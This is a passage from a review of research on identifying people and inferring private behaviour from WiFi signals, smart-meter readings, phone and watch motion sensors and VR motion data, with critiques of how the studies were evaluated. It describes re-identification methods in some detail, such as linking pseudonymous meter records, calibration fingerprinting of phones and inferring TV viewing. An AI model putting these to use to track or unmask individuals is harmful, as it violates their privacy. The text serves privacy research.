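With no background, a standard model scored 63% under a random split and 62% on whole recordings it had never seen. With a strong background, it scored 100% under the random split but 50%, the same as guessing, on new recordings. The real difference between the classes was the same with and without the background, so the background had inflated the random-split score and left the model unable to classify new recordings.

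A theorem by the mathematician Thomas Cover explains why this happens so easily when there are few recordings. Suppose that each of N recordings is a point described by p features, and that each point has one of two labels. If the points are in no special arrangement, the probability that a flat boundary can separate the two labels is

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to p − 1

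This equals 1 when N is at most p and falls to one half when N is twice p. With eight recordings and 19 background features, a model can therefore always find a boundary that sorts the recordings correctly, even if the labels are meaningless. More segments from the same eight recordings do not help, because they cluster around the same eight points.

Shulman found the same effect in DroneRF, a public collection of real drone signals. It contains only four independent recordings of each of the two drone models he compared. He used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications. The average score for the two drone models was 0.74 when he split the data randomly between training and testing, and 0.46, about the level of guessing, when he tested on whole recordings held out from training.

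His study did not involve people, but the same reasoning applies to WiFi identification. The Karlsruhe researchers avoided the worst version of the problem by assigning each complete walk to either training or testing. But *BFId* contains only one visit per person, so each label identifies both a person and a visit. No way of dividing the recordings could have shown whether the network had learned to identify the person or the visit.

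*Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (Bhat, Karnaukh and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of two WiFi bands, is more exposed to the problem. It recorded 20 people walking while 5 GHz and 60 GHz equipment ran side by side. Waves are 5 millimetres long at 60 GHz and 6 centimetres long at 5 GHz, so smaller movements produce a measurable change at 60 GHz. With ten measurements a second on both bands, accuracy across 160 model configurations averaged 91.2% at 60 GHz and 84.3% at 5 GHz.

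The researchers cut the recordings into five-second pieces and used 70% of them for training and 15% for testing. The size of their dataset suggests that it holds about one two-minute recording per person. If so, many of the test pieces were recorded within seconds of a training piece, and 91.2% may considerably overestimate how well the system would do on another day.

The comparison between the bands is more reliable than the scores, because both used the same data split. But a sensor that records finer detail about the walker also records finer detail about the room. Bhat and colleagues found that subtracting a recording of the empty room raised one network's accuracy at 60 GHz from 29% to 85% but had almost no effect at 5 GHz. Much of the advantage of 60 GHz also disappeared when the 5 GHz equipment took 200 measurements a second. Without the LSTM-based networks, which performed poorly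 on such long sequences, average accuracy was 91.5% at 60 GHz and 90.1% at 5 GHz.

The 5 GHz routers already in people's homes can't use a 60 GHz signal, because that requires a different radio. They may need only different software, though, to take measurements more often.

### Whether better methods could close the gap

Todt and colleagues suspect that the design of the WiFi systems partly caused the cross-session failure. Most end in a softmax layer, which learns to label each signal and can use any feature that separates the labels, even one that lasts only a day. At least two-thirds of the people in the training data had come only once, so their data could not show which features would persist.

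Most of the camera systems instead learn to turn each recording into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that two recordings of the same person have similar lists. Training such a system on pairs of recordings from different days would penalize it for relying on things that change, such as shoes and furniture. Todt and colleagues recommend developing such systems for WiFi and expect results to improve.

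The explanation is plausible but untested, and one of the researchers' results counts slightly against it. FreeSense, one of the CSI systems in the benchmark, has no softmax layer. It compares a new recording directly with stored ones and picks the closest match, yet it also scored no more than 1.8% across sessions. This is weak evidence, because FreeSense had already done poorly on the full group within a session. The researchers also retuned five randomly chosen combinations of sensor and system for the cross-session test. This helped only with radar, where accuracy stayed below 10%.

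*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) presents a WiFi system of the recommended kind. Its network converts each CSI recording into a signature and uses the similarity of two signatures to measure how likely they are to belong to the same person. During training, the network receives two lists of recordings of the same people, with one recording per person in each list. It compares every recording in the first list with every recording in the second, and training adjusts the network until each signature from the first list is most similar to the same person's signature from the second.

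*WhoFi* ranked the right person first in 95.5% of searches when it used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and in 77.7% when it used an LSTM trained in the same way. But the recordings, taken from an existing public dataset, covered only 14 people, with 60 short walks each. They come already divided into 546 for training and 294 for testing. That is exactly 39 and 21 per person, which suggests that the same 14 people appear in both parts.

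The participants wore a T-shirt for some walks, added a coat for others and a backpack for the rest. This is more variety than in most WiFi datasets, but Avola and colleagues did not hold back one outfit for testing or test recognition on a later day. *WhoFi* therefore shows that a representation-based system can learn from CSI, but not that the representation remains reliable across outfits or days.

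A better test would need many people recorded on several days, and the available datasets are small. *XGait* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier public datasets for WiFi tracking and identification. Six contain 20 people or fewer, and access to the seventh, which has 100, is restricted. The paper's own dataset has more than 22,000 walks by 27 people in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room. It includes curved paths and turns, whereas most earlier datasets kept people to fixed routes. Fifteen people walked in both the laboratory and the home, so researchers can test whether a system trained in one building recognises the same people in another, although fifteen is too few to show how it would perform on a large group.

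Systems based on representations can also reject strangers, which a plain softmax classifier cannot do. Braga and colleagues found that many WiFi studies leave out the error rates needed to judge this. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026) describes an exception, an earlier system tested on 25 people. That system identified people with up to 97.9% accuracy in closed-set tests. When it checked whether an unfamiliar walker matched a claimed identity, its equal error rate was 10.8%. At that threshold, a system looking for one person among 10,000 strangers would wrongly flag about 1,080 of them.

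### Matching WiFi to video

All of these systems need earlier WiFi recordings of the people they identify. XModal-ID, which Korany and colleagues presented in 2019, was designed to work without them. It compares a WiFi recording of someone behind a wall with video footage of candidates and looks for the one whose walk fits the signal. Todt and colleagues list its accuracy as 80% with six people.

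This approach could make labels much easier to obtain, because an operator with security footage of a person would not need an earlier WiFi recording of them or their phone's address. The approach also avoids one weakness of the single-session tests. A video contains no trace of the WiFi background in another room, so the system cannot match the video to a WiFi recording by recognising the session. It has to use something that both sensors capture, such as the rhythm of the person's stride.

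But guessing among six candidates is right 17% of the time, and 80% accuracy with so few people gives little indication of how accurate the system would be with hundreds. Still, XModal-ID is a reason not to treat the cross-session results in *MultiGait* as proof that WiFi contains no lasting information about how a person walks.

### Several people at once

In the Karlsruhe experiments, people walked through the signal one at a time. When several people move at once, their reflections add together at the receiver, and the system has to separate them before it can identify anyone. Custance and colleagues tested this with ESP32s, cheap WiFi chips that can report CSI. Ten people walked alone or in groups of two or five, in a laboratory and a furnished classroom.

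The researchers tried six mathematical methods for splitting the combined signal into separate sources. From each source they calculated 22 summary features, such as its main frequency and how much it varied, and gave these to a standard classifier. Overall accuracy ranged from 39% to 56% across the methods. The best method treated the signal as a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another out. It scored 47% in the laboratory and 60% in the classroom.

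Custance and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the hardware. Their devices recorded only the signal's amplitude, on 52 sub-frequencies and three antennas, and none of the six methods separated people cleanly. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the analysis. All six methods fed the same 22 features into the same type of classifier, so weak features or a weak classifier would have held back every method. A network that learned its own features might have done better with the same signals.

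Other details make the scores hard to interpret. The researchers do not explain how they split the recordings between training and testing. They ran their ten-person scenario only six times, and only one person walked at a time while the others sat, so the study never tested more than five people walking together. They also define a measure of how much accuracy drops between two people and ten, but the values they publish for it match the change in accuracy between the laboratory and the classroom.

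Better equipment seems to help with small groups. Custance and colleagues cite MUID, a system that uses an array of antennas to work out the direction each reflection comes from. Its developers reported high accuracy for two and three people walking at once, but accuracy fell when the walkers were close together. A hallway at home, where people usually pass one or two at a time, is therefore a much easier place to identify someone than a busy shop or a protest march.

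## What electricity meters reveal about a household

An electricity meter detects people only through the appliances they use. It records one total for the whole household, so when two people make breakfast, the reading doesn't show which of them turned on the kettle.

Traditional meters gave the electricity company one figure per billing period. Smart meters record consumption at regular intervals and send the readings automatically, which helps companies forecast demand and charge different prices at different times of day. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that the United Kingdom had almost 30 million smart meters by June 2022, and that a European Union task force aims to have them in 92% of homes by 2030.

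### Separating appliances from the total

Load disaggregation splits a building's total electricity use into the use of separate appliances. It starts from a sum:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t) + e(t)

P is the total power at time t, each p is the power drawn by one appliance, and e covers measurement noise and appliances the model leaves out. The meter measures only P. Many combinations of appliances could add up to the same total, so the method also needs information about how appliances behave.

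*Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, an overview taken from George Hart's 1992 paper of the same name, describes how to detect appliances switching on and off from a household's total power use. Many appliances draw fairly steady power while they run, so the total steps up when one starts and steps down by the same amount when it stops. Hart's method finds these steps, groups them by size and pairs each rise with a matching fall.

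Here is an invented example with one reading a minute.

| Minutes | Total power | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 150 W | – | Background load |
| 2–3 | 250 W | +100 W | Refrigerator starts |
| 4–6 | 2,250 W | +2,000 W | Kettle starts |
| 7–9 | 250 W | −2,000 W | Kettle stops |
| 10–11 | 150 W | −100 W | Refrigerator stops |

The two 2,000-watt steps are the kettle switching on and then off three minutes later, so it used 100 watt-hours. The two 100-watt steps show that the refrigerator ran for eight minutes and used about 13 watt-hours. The remaining 150 watts come from equipment that stayed on throughout, such as a router, and this method can't split that total by device.

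Different appliances can produce the same step, so Hart also used reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and an appliance without doing useful work. Motors draw a lot of it and heating elements almost none. The refrigerator in Hart's example draws 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 units of reactive power, which distinguishes it from a 250-watt lamp. Reactive power doesn't separate the kettle from a 2,000-watt heater, but timing can, because a kettle stops after a few minutes and a heater may cycle on and off all evening.

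Real readings are less tidy than the figures in the table. Motors draw a brief surge when they start, and the supply voltage drifts, which changes how much power an appliance takes. Norford and colleagues described an algorithm in 1992 that ignores the surge by waiting for three consecutive one-second readings that roughly agree. It then rescales each step in power to what it would have been at the standard American 120 volts.

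Appliances that switch at nearly the same moment are harder to tell apart because their steps merge. An algorithm can test which combination of appliances best explains the total, but each extra appliance doubles the number of combinations, so twenty appliances that are each either on or off have more than a million. Hart found appliances with continuously variable power, such as dimmed lights, difficult to monitor because they don't produce clear steps. His 1989 paper, *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, discussed the danger that others might misuse the method.

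### Networks that learn an appliance's pattern

A washing machine produces a complicated trace. Its motor cycles rapidly on and off, and its power climbs towards the end as the drum begins to spin fast. People can learn to recognise this pattern on a graph, but writing reliable rules for it is slow work. Kelly and Knottenbelt (2015), in *Neural NILM*, trained neural networks to learn such patterns from examples. (NILM stands for non-intrusive load monitoring, another name for load disaggregation.)

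The researchers trained a separate network for each of five appliances: kettle, refrigerator, microwave, washing machine and dishwasher. Each network received a window of total power readings, taken six seconds apart, and estimated what its appliance was doing. The window covered 13 minutes for the kettle and two and a half hours for the dishwasher. It had to contain most of an appliance's cycle, but too long a window made the estimates worse. When the researchers doubled the refrigerator's window from 512 readings to 1,024, the F1 score of one of their three network designs fell from 0.82 to 0.68, and another design failed to learn anything useful.

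The data came from five homes where meters recorded individual appliances as well as the total. Because a home's total load is the sum of its appliances' loads, Kelly and Knottenbelt could create extra training data by combining appliance cycles at random. They used equal amounts of real and artificial data, which seemed to help the networks work in new homes. Averaged over the five appliances, all three network designs scored better than two older methods, and they also worked well in a home not in the training data.

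These networks need separate measurements of a home's appliances only during training, so they can be used for surveillance without those measurements, which an outsider rarely has. They also need little computing power to run. Kelly and Knottenbelt estimated that if a week of one home's data took a second to process, 16 computers with graphics processors could keep up with 10 million homes. But they tested only appliances with a large or distinctive load. Smaller loads, such as phone chargers and games consoles, tend to be indistinguishable from noise.

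Research in 2026 has moved towards more general models. *Ask for Any Appliance* (2026) presents a foundation model (one model meant to serve many tasks) that a user directs to a particular appliance with a prompt. Researchers are still working on how to make models reliable in homes they were not trained on, the problem addressed by both *Lightweight and Scalable Transfer Learning Framework for Load Disaggregation* (2026) and *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026). Other researchers aim for models small enough to run on modest hardware, as in *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026).

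In this field, "low-frequency" usually means one reading a second or slower, as opposed to thousands of readings a second. A low-frequency system can therefore still need far more readings than an electricity company receives.

### Seconds, minutes and half-hours

The kettle is easy to find in the example above because the meter records a reading every minute. If it reported five-minute averages instead, the same events would produce readings of 610, 1,050 and 150 watts. Starting from the 150-watt background, the changes would be +460, +440 and −900 watts, none of which matches an appliance.

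 The three averages are still correct, but they no longer show when anything switched.

A half-hour reading doesn't show even the rough shape of power use over time. If the home stays at its background level for the rest of the half-hour, the meter reports 0.188 kilowatt-hours. A 227-watt appliance running for the full 30 minutes on top of the background load would give the same figure, so even a better algorithm couldn't tell the two apart from that reading alone. Something that draws several kilowatts for hours, such as a car charger, would still stand out.

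In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010) show the same loss of detail in real data. From one reading a second, their software told apart the stove, coffee maker, toaster and two computer screens used around breakfast, but readings every 30 seconds revealed little about any of them.

Electricity companies usually collect readings much less often than that. *How unique is weekly smart meter data?* (Radovanovic, Unterweger and colleagues, 2022) says many countries use 15-minute intervals. Half-hourly readings are typical in the United Kingdom. In 2010, early smart meters in Ontario reported every 5 to 60 minutes, and the American utility PECO had just chosen a supplier whose meters supported one-minute intervals.

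A meter can take frequent readings but send only totals at longer intervals. A change of settings or software could then release the more detailed data. If the hardware measures only once an hour, getting that detail would require a new meter.

### Daily routines

Molina-Markham and colleagues wanted to know how much someone could learn about a household without first studying its appliances. They fitted monitors to the circuit breakers of three homes and recorded total power every second for two months. Meters of the time logged readings less often, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the patterns they found would not have been visible in those meters' data.

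Their software grouped neighbouring readings into segments, such as a stretch of constant power, and gave similar segments the same label. It then recorded when each segment began, how long it lasted and how large the initial step was. To filter out appliances that run by themselves, the researchers looked at periods when the residents were away. In one home, a dehumidifier ran for two hours in every four and an air recirculator for 20 minutes in every hour. The remaining data mostly reflected human activity.

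The labels had no meaning until the researchers matched the segments to diaries, in which residents recorded for at least three days roughly when they used each appliance and light switch. The researchers could then identify mornings, evenings and absences over the following weeks. One researcher found the time of a break-in to his car because the thief had set off a motion-activated light in the carport.

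The paper also lists private questions that meter data might answer, and how often the meter would have to be read to answer each one. Readings every hour or minute might show whether someone stayed home on sick leave or slept through the night. Finding out whether they ate a hot breakfast would take readings every second. These intervals are the researchers' judgements. The study, which used three homes and a few days of diaries, shows that the inferences are possible but does not measure how often they would be right.

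### Television programmes

Some televisions use less power in dark scenes than in bright ones, so a film affects the pattern of a household's electricity use. *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues, 2012) tested whether that pattern was enough to identify the film. In a German home, the researchers used a commercial smart meter that sent a reading to the supplier's server every two seconds. The supplier's contract promised encryption, but the researchers found that the meter sent the readings unencrypted.

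The home's LCD television drew about 70 watts more for a white picture than for a black one. Its power rose with brightness up to a fairly dark shade of grey and then levelled off. The researchers therefore predicted the relative power for each frame as

m = b / b_min if b is below b_min, and 1 otherwise

where b is the brightness of the frame and b_min is the brightness at which the television reaches full power. They averaged the predictions over two seconds, usually 50 frames, and compared them with the meter readings in five-minute chunks. For the openings of two films and a television episode, the correlation between prediction and measurement was between 0.93 and 0.98. Only lights and equipment on standby were running at the time.

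They then searched 653 video files for matches to 12 chunks. According to the paper's text, the best settings identified 11 of the 12 with one false match, but its results table lists eight with no false matches. The researchers chose these settings by comparing results on the same 12 chunks, so performance on new material could be worse.

When a family of four used their other appliances normally, the software falsely detected an average of 35.5 film chunks a day. Some were easy to dismiss, such as a match with a power swing of more than 4,000 watts, far too large for a television. Requiring two matching chunks from the same film removed the false matches in these experiments, but searching every film ever made would produce many more candidates.

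The type of television made a large difference. Greveler and colleagues tested five more sets, each with a meter. A Sony LCD gave no usable match for any of the four items they report, and an LG LCD, whose power varied by only about 1.5 watts, gave one usable match. News programmes hardly change in brightness, so they were also hard to identify on LCD sets.

Live television is easier to identify, because the software only has to compare the trace with what a few dozen channels are showing. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) reports 93.6% accuracy with 20 reference channels. The researchers added realistic noise from other appliances, but assumed that only one television was on and that it was showing a live broadcast. The test only included channels on the reference list, so the accuracy figure doesn't cover streamed films or unlisted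 channels.

The German experiment relied on a reading every two seconds, or 900 for each one that a half-hourly meter sends. Averaging over half an hour removes the sequence of light and dark scenes, so a utility with half-hourly data could not use this method.

### What hourly readings still show

Hourly readings are too coarse to show when someone uses a kettle, but they still show much of the household's schedule. In *Smart Metering De-Pseudonymization*, Jawurek, Johns and Rieck (2011) analysed 221 days of hourly data from 53 homes. They calculated each home's usual pattern and looked for days that departed from it. One home used an exceptional amount of electricity on 25 December. Another used almost none before nine o'clock one morning and a lot that afternoon, which the researchers interpreted as someone moving in.

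They also compared weekdays with weekends. In one home, electricity use on Monday 24 May 2010 looked like that of a weekend, which suggested that someone had the day off. That date was Whit Monday, a public holiday in Germany, so if the home was in Germany, the holiday may explain the pattern. The researchers had no information about the residents, so they could not check any of these interpretations.

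Longer intervals between readings hid only some of these days. With one reading a day, the high consumption on 25 December was still visible, but the unusual Monday was not.

Researchers have also tried to infer who lives in a home. Cretu and colleagues cite studies that predicted occupancy, the number of residents, unemployment and socio-economic status from meter data "under certain conditions". They note that many of the sensitive inferences they list relied on readings taken more than once an hour. Occupancy is among the more plausible inferences from coarse data, because an empty home tends to use little electricity, at a steady rate. But a sleeping household can look much the same, and a heating timer can make an empty home look occupied.

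### Linking a household's records over time

Companies that share meter data with analysts often replace customers' names with random numbers, called pseudonyms. Some also change the numbers regularly, for example every week, so that nobody can assemble a long record of one home. Several studies have tested whether a home's consumption pattern is distinctive enough to link its records under different pseudonyms. This is re-identification, as with WiFi, but of a household and its appliances together rather than an individual.

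Jawurek and colleagues divided the range of possible consumption into 100 bands and noted which band each hourly reading fell into. This gave 24 × 100 = 2,400 yes-or-no features for each day. For each home, they trained a classifier to distinguish its days from those of other homes. After training on 60 days, the system matched 14 days of data from a different period to the right home 83% of the time. With 30 days to match, accuracy rose above 90%. Taking fewer readings reduced accuracy to almost 70% at eight a day and about 4% at one a day, compared with about 2% for guessing.

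In *Re-identification of Smart Meter data*, Buchmann, Böhm and colleagues (2012) used much simpler information: 12 features calculated from a week of hourly readings, including the first rise in the morning, the consumption between 4 and 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the lowest reading of the week, which reflects equipment that is always on. Comparing two consecutive weeks, they correctly matched 68.3% of 180 homes, or 63.3% when they weighted all 12 features equally. But they divided the homes into five groups for testing, and Cretu and colleagues describe the task as a search among 36 candidates, not 180.

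Matching electricity data to the right home gets much harder as the number of homes grows. *A study on data de-pseudonymization in the smart grid* (2015) simplified Buchmann's method and found that its accuracy fell as the number of homes grew to 400. Cretu and colleagues then tested the older methods on 5,139 British homes. Jawurek's method identified the right home 14.7% of the time and Buchmann's only 0.6%.

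Their own method did much better on the same homes. It learns a representation, as Todt and colleagues recommend for WiFi, with a neural network that turns the 168 hourly readings in a week into a list of 32 numbers. In training, the network receives two weeks from one home and one week from another, and it minimises

L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + λ)

where A and P are the lists for the same home, N is the list for the other home, d is the distance between two lists, and λ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero only when the other home is further away than the matching one by at least the margin. To link a new week, the system picks the home with the nearest list.

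The table compares the main results, all from hourly readings.

| Study | Homes compared | Records linked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jawurek and colleagues | 53 | 14 days, after training on 60 | 83% |
| Buchmann and colleagues | 36 at a time | Consecutive weeks | 68.3% |
| Cretu and colleagues | 5,139 | Consecutive weeks | 54.5% |
| Cretu and colleagues, with gas readings | 5,139 | Consecutive weeks | 73.4% |
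| Cretu and colleagues, larger group | 67,309 | Consecutive weeks | 29.2% |

A random guess among 67,309 homes would be right about once in 67,000 attempts, so 29.2% is a strong result. The network also worked on homes that weren't in its training data. When Cretu and colleagues tested it on 5,139 such homes, accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 52.2%. Someone could therefore train the network on one set of customers and use it on another.

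Unlike the single-session WiFi tests, these experiments compared data from separate weeks. Accuracy declined as the gap between the two weeks grew to eight weeks, with a steep drop after four. The researchers suggest that an outside event may have caused that drop. They did not test longer gaps, so it is unclear whether a home's record from January could be matched to its record from July, when heating, lighting and daily habits differ.

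Every home in the second week was also in the first, so these were closed-set tests. In practice, some customers move or change supplier, and the nearest match for a newcomer is always wrong. An attacker can partly judge whether a match is reliable by checking how much closer the best candidate is than the second best. With electricity and gas data, one threshold for this gap kept 63.3% of the correct matches and 5% of the wrong ones. By those rates, an attacker would correctly link about 46% of homes and wrongly link about 1%. (The paper gives the first figure as 39.8%, which does not follow from its rates.) The researchers did not test how well the threshold rejects homes that have no match.

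Cretu and colleagues found that rounding electricity readings to two significant digits gave little protection, because accuracy hardly changed. Rounding to one digit cut accuracy to 30%, but it also made the data useless for purposes such as measuring small energy savings. Changing the pseudonyms less often made linking easier, and accuracy rose to about 84% with four weeks of electricity data under each pseudonym.

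### From a linked record to a name

An attacker needs outside information about a known household to put a name to a linked record, and a monthly bill can be enough. *De-pseudonymization of Smart Metering Data* (2018) describes an experiment with about 6,500 meters in which researchers matched identifiable billing data to detailed pseudonymous readings and identified every customer.

 Changing the pseudonyms every week is meant to prevent this, because a monthly total can't be compared with a single week of readings.

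An attacker could first link the weeks and then compare the total. Joining four weeks takes three correct links in a row, and Cretu and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 0.545³, or about 16%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier method. This assumes that each link succeeds independently. Some homes have much more regular habits than others and are probably easier to link every time. If so, the share of homes with all four weeks correctly linked would be higher than 16%.

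Other outside information might also help someone identify a household's record. Buchmann and colleagues imagine a grid company employee who knows that a neighbour uses the coffee machine at 7:15 and the microwave at 13:30. Jawurek and colleagues suggest that an employer could match staff holidays and business trips to absences in the data, find an employee's record and then check what happened at home on sick days. Neither group tested its scenario. The first would also need readings frequent enough to show a coffee machine, while hourly data would show absences of several days.

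Daily totals can also identify a household if the attacker already knows some of them. Cretu and colleagues cite a study in which the totals for three consecutive days were enough to single out 90% of 25 million people. This is far higher than the 4% that Jawurek and colleagues obtained with one reading a day, because their system had to recognise a home from its habits on different days. An attacker who knows the totals for particular days only has to look for the same numbers.

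## What accelerometers and other motion sensors reveal

A phone or watch usually moves with one person, so its motion sensors record that person's behaviour, while a household electricity meter combines the behaviour of several people. The two main sensors are the accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and the gyroscope, which measures how fast the device is turning. Both measure on three axes.

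Inside an accelerometer, a tiny weight called the proof mass hangs on springs. When the phone speeds up, slows down or shakes, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. Ji, Wang and Zhang give the relationship for movements slower than the mass's own natural vibration in *From Profiling to Parameterization* (2026):

a ≈ (k / m) · x

where a is the acceleration, k is the stiffness of the springs, m is the mass and x is how far the mass has shifted inside its housing. Gravity pulls on the mass too, so a phone lying still on a table measures 1 g, and the axis that registers it shows which way is down. A gyroscope contains a vibrating mass that rotation pushes sideways.

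### From raw readings to a prediction

A wrist accelerometer that takes 80 readings a second produces almost seven million a day on each axis. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, turned recordings of this kind into guesses about who was wearing the device. NHANES is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which recruits a representative sample of the US population. Their method has four steps:

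1. They combine the three axes into one figure, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same if the device rotates on the wrist.
2. An algorithm searches the recording for the pattern of a stride and keeps only stretches of walking that last at least ten seconds.
3. They cut the walking into one-second windows. Within each window, they pair every reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier, place the pairs on a 12-by-12 grid and count how many fall in each cell. They repeat this for gaps of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds, which gives 3 × 144 = 432 counts, or features, per second.
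4. They train a separate model for each person, which estimates how likely it is that a given second of walking belongs to that person. A new recording goes to the person whose model gives the highest score.

The grid captures the rhythm of a walk by recording how hard the wrist is accelerating at one moment and again a fraction of a second later. Using only walking data was essential. When the researchers used three minutes of randomly chosen activity per person instead of three minutes of walking, the accuracy of one version of their system fell from 34% to 0.13%.

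### Who receives the readings

An ordinary Android app can read the accelerometer, even at high sampling rates, without asking the user for permission. A watch typically sends its readings to its maker's app, and the wearer may share them with a doctor, an insurer or an employer's fitness programme.

Virtual-reality headsets share their data more widely. A typical system tracks the position and orientation of the headset and two hand controllers 60 to 144 times a second, and the game uses this data to draw the scene. A multiplayer game also sends the data to a server, which forwards it to the other players' devices so that each can draw everyone else as a moving figure, or avatar.

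*SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on headset motion and sorts possible attackers by how they obtain the data. The maker of the headset sees everything the sensors record. App developers and other users see what the system shares during a session, and another player could film an avatar and estimate its joint positions. A third group works from existing recordings, such as research datasets and the replays that players publish with their high scores. In that last case, it may be impossible to find out who downloaded the data.

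### Recognising the device

Motion readings can identify the sensor as well as the person carrying it. Small manufacturing differences make each accelerometer respond slightly differently to the same movement. In *AccelPrint*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2014) proposed that advertisers could use these differences to follow a phone without cookies or device numbers. Dey's master's thesis on the same work reports tests on 80 separate chips, 25 Android phones and two tablets. Precision (the share of matches that were right) and recall (the share of each device's recordings that the system found) were both above 96%.

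Manufacturers often correct such errors by measuring each device in the factory and storing its corrections. The corrections can themselves give the device away, as Zhang, Beresford and Sheret showed in *SensorID* (2019). In simplified form, the sensor produces a whole number n, and the phone reports

reading = g · n + b

where g and b are the corrections for that particular phone. Suppose one phone's g is 0.0610 and another's is 0.0612. Every difference between two readings from the first phone is then a multiple of 0.0610, so an app that collects enough readings can work out g. With three axes and more than one sensor, there are many such values to combine.

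*Calibration Fingerprint Attacks for Smartphones* (2019), a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reported an estimate that an app could obtain about 67 bits of identifying information from an iPhone 6S. A website could obtain about 42 bits, enough in principle to distinguish more than four trillion devices. In iOS 12.2, Apple changed its software to stop apps from doing this and turned off motion-sensor access in its mobile browser by default. *Tracking Mobile Web Users Through Motion Sensors* (2016) had also examined tracking by websites. It combined several motion sensors and played sounds, some of them inaudible, to make a phone's peculiarities easier to measure.

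A device fingerprint works even when the phone is lying on a table, but stops working when the owner replaces the phone. Recognition by movement requires the person to move, but could still identify them on a new device. Experiments do not always distinguish between the two methods. In the US surveys described below, each participant wore a single accelerometer all week, so a model that had learned to recognise the accelerometer would have appeared to recognise the person. The coarse features used in these studies probably hide most of the sensor's errors, but only a test in which people switched devices could confirm that.

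### Recognising a walk on another day

Koffman and colleagues used recordings of NHANES participants' daily lives from 2011 to 2014. They ran two tests, each with 135 seconds of walking per person for training and 45 for testing. In the first, they drew both sets at random from the whole week, so a test second could come from the same walk as a training second. In the second, the two sets came from different days.

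Among 100 people, the basic version of their system ranked the right person first 78% of the time with mixed days and 28% with separate days. On the full groups, its scores fell to 9.7% with mixed days and 0.03% with separate days. The researchers then raised accuracy with mixed days to 41% among 13,367 people by repeating each person's own examples during training, so that everyone else's did not outweigh them. With separate days, their best result among 10,770 people was 5.2%. They got it by using one model to pick the most likely 1% of candidates and a second model trained to tell only those apart.

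A score of 5.2% is still more than 500 times better than guessing, and it came from very short recordings. With 30 minutes of walking per person, the basic system's accuracy on separate days rose to 59% among 100 people and was 27% among 1,541. A company with months of data from a customer's watch could therefore do considerably better, although habits, injuries and shoes also change over months. In the researchers' earlier work with 153 people, accuracy was 98% on walks from the same session and 54% on walks at least a week apart.

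These results are a reason for caution about broader claims. The review *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that every study it examined re-identified people with high accuracy from wearable data, even from small fragments of it. But before NHANES, studies that recognised people from wrist accelerometer data had at most 175 participants, and most had 50 or fewer.

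### Re-identification from activity totals

An attacker who has other information may not need detailed readings. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical employer that holds its employees' names, personal details and activity records because it runs a fitness programme. A healthcare organisation then shares patient records with the employer, removing the names but leaving in the personal details and activity data. If the employer can match the two sets, it learns which health record belongs to which employee.

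The researchers simulated this with 14,451 people from earlier NHANES surveys, who had worn an accelerometer on the hip for a week. They added up each person's activity in 20-minute blocks, trained their models on data from Monday to Wednesday and tested them on data from Thursday and Friday. They also gave the models each person's age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth.

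The best model matched 94.9% of the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey to the right record. But the six details, which included age, income and education, matched 81.2% on their own, because few people in a group that size share all six. Activity data alone matched 5.9%. Adding it to the six details cut the share of failures from about 19% to 5%, mainly by separating people whose details were identical.

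Accuracy dropped to 32% when the models had only age and sex to go with the activity data. Using one activity total per day instead of one every 20 minutes reduced accuracy much less. The models still matched 87% of adults, mostly because of the personal details. Daily totals alone matched only 0.2%.

Na and colleagues also tested two datasets that only partly overlapped, with 60% of people in both and the rest in only one. The system could answer that a record had no match, and it was right for 90.5% of the adults tested. The researchers expect accuracy to fall substantially with less overlap.

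If the employer and the healthcare organisation had data from the same tracker for the same days, the employer could just look for identical numbers, as with known daily electricity totals.

### Virtual-reality players

The largest study of identification by movement, *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people in more than 40 countries playing the game Beat Saber. Players swing two virtual swords at blocks that fly towards them in time with music. The recordings came from BeatLeader, an extension that many players install. It uploads their scores to a public ranking, along with a full recording of their head and hand movements.

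The researchers assumed that the attacker was a game server or another player, both of whom receive motion data during normal play. The attacker also needed about five minutes of earlier recordings from every player, labelled with that player's account. The test was closed-set, meaning that everyone to be identified was already among the recorded players.

The features describe how a player moves in the second before and the second after cutting a block. For the headset and each of the two controllers, the system uses three numbers for position and four for orientation. It summarises each number by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 features for each second. Another 22 features describe the block and the cut, such as the block's position and the angle of the swing, bringing the total to 232. The information about the block allows the system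 to compare players who are responding to the same thing.

One model could not easily distinguish between more than 50,000 players, so the researchers trained ten models on about 5,500 players each. They then shuffled the players into ten new groups and trained ten more models. The two models trained on the right player tend to give the same answer, while the others give different wrong answers. A few extra models separated players whom the first twenty often confused.

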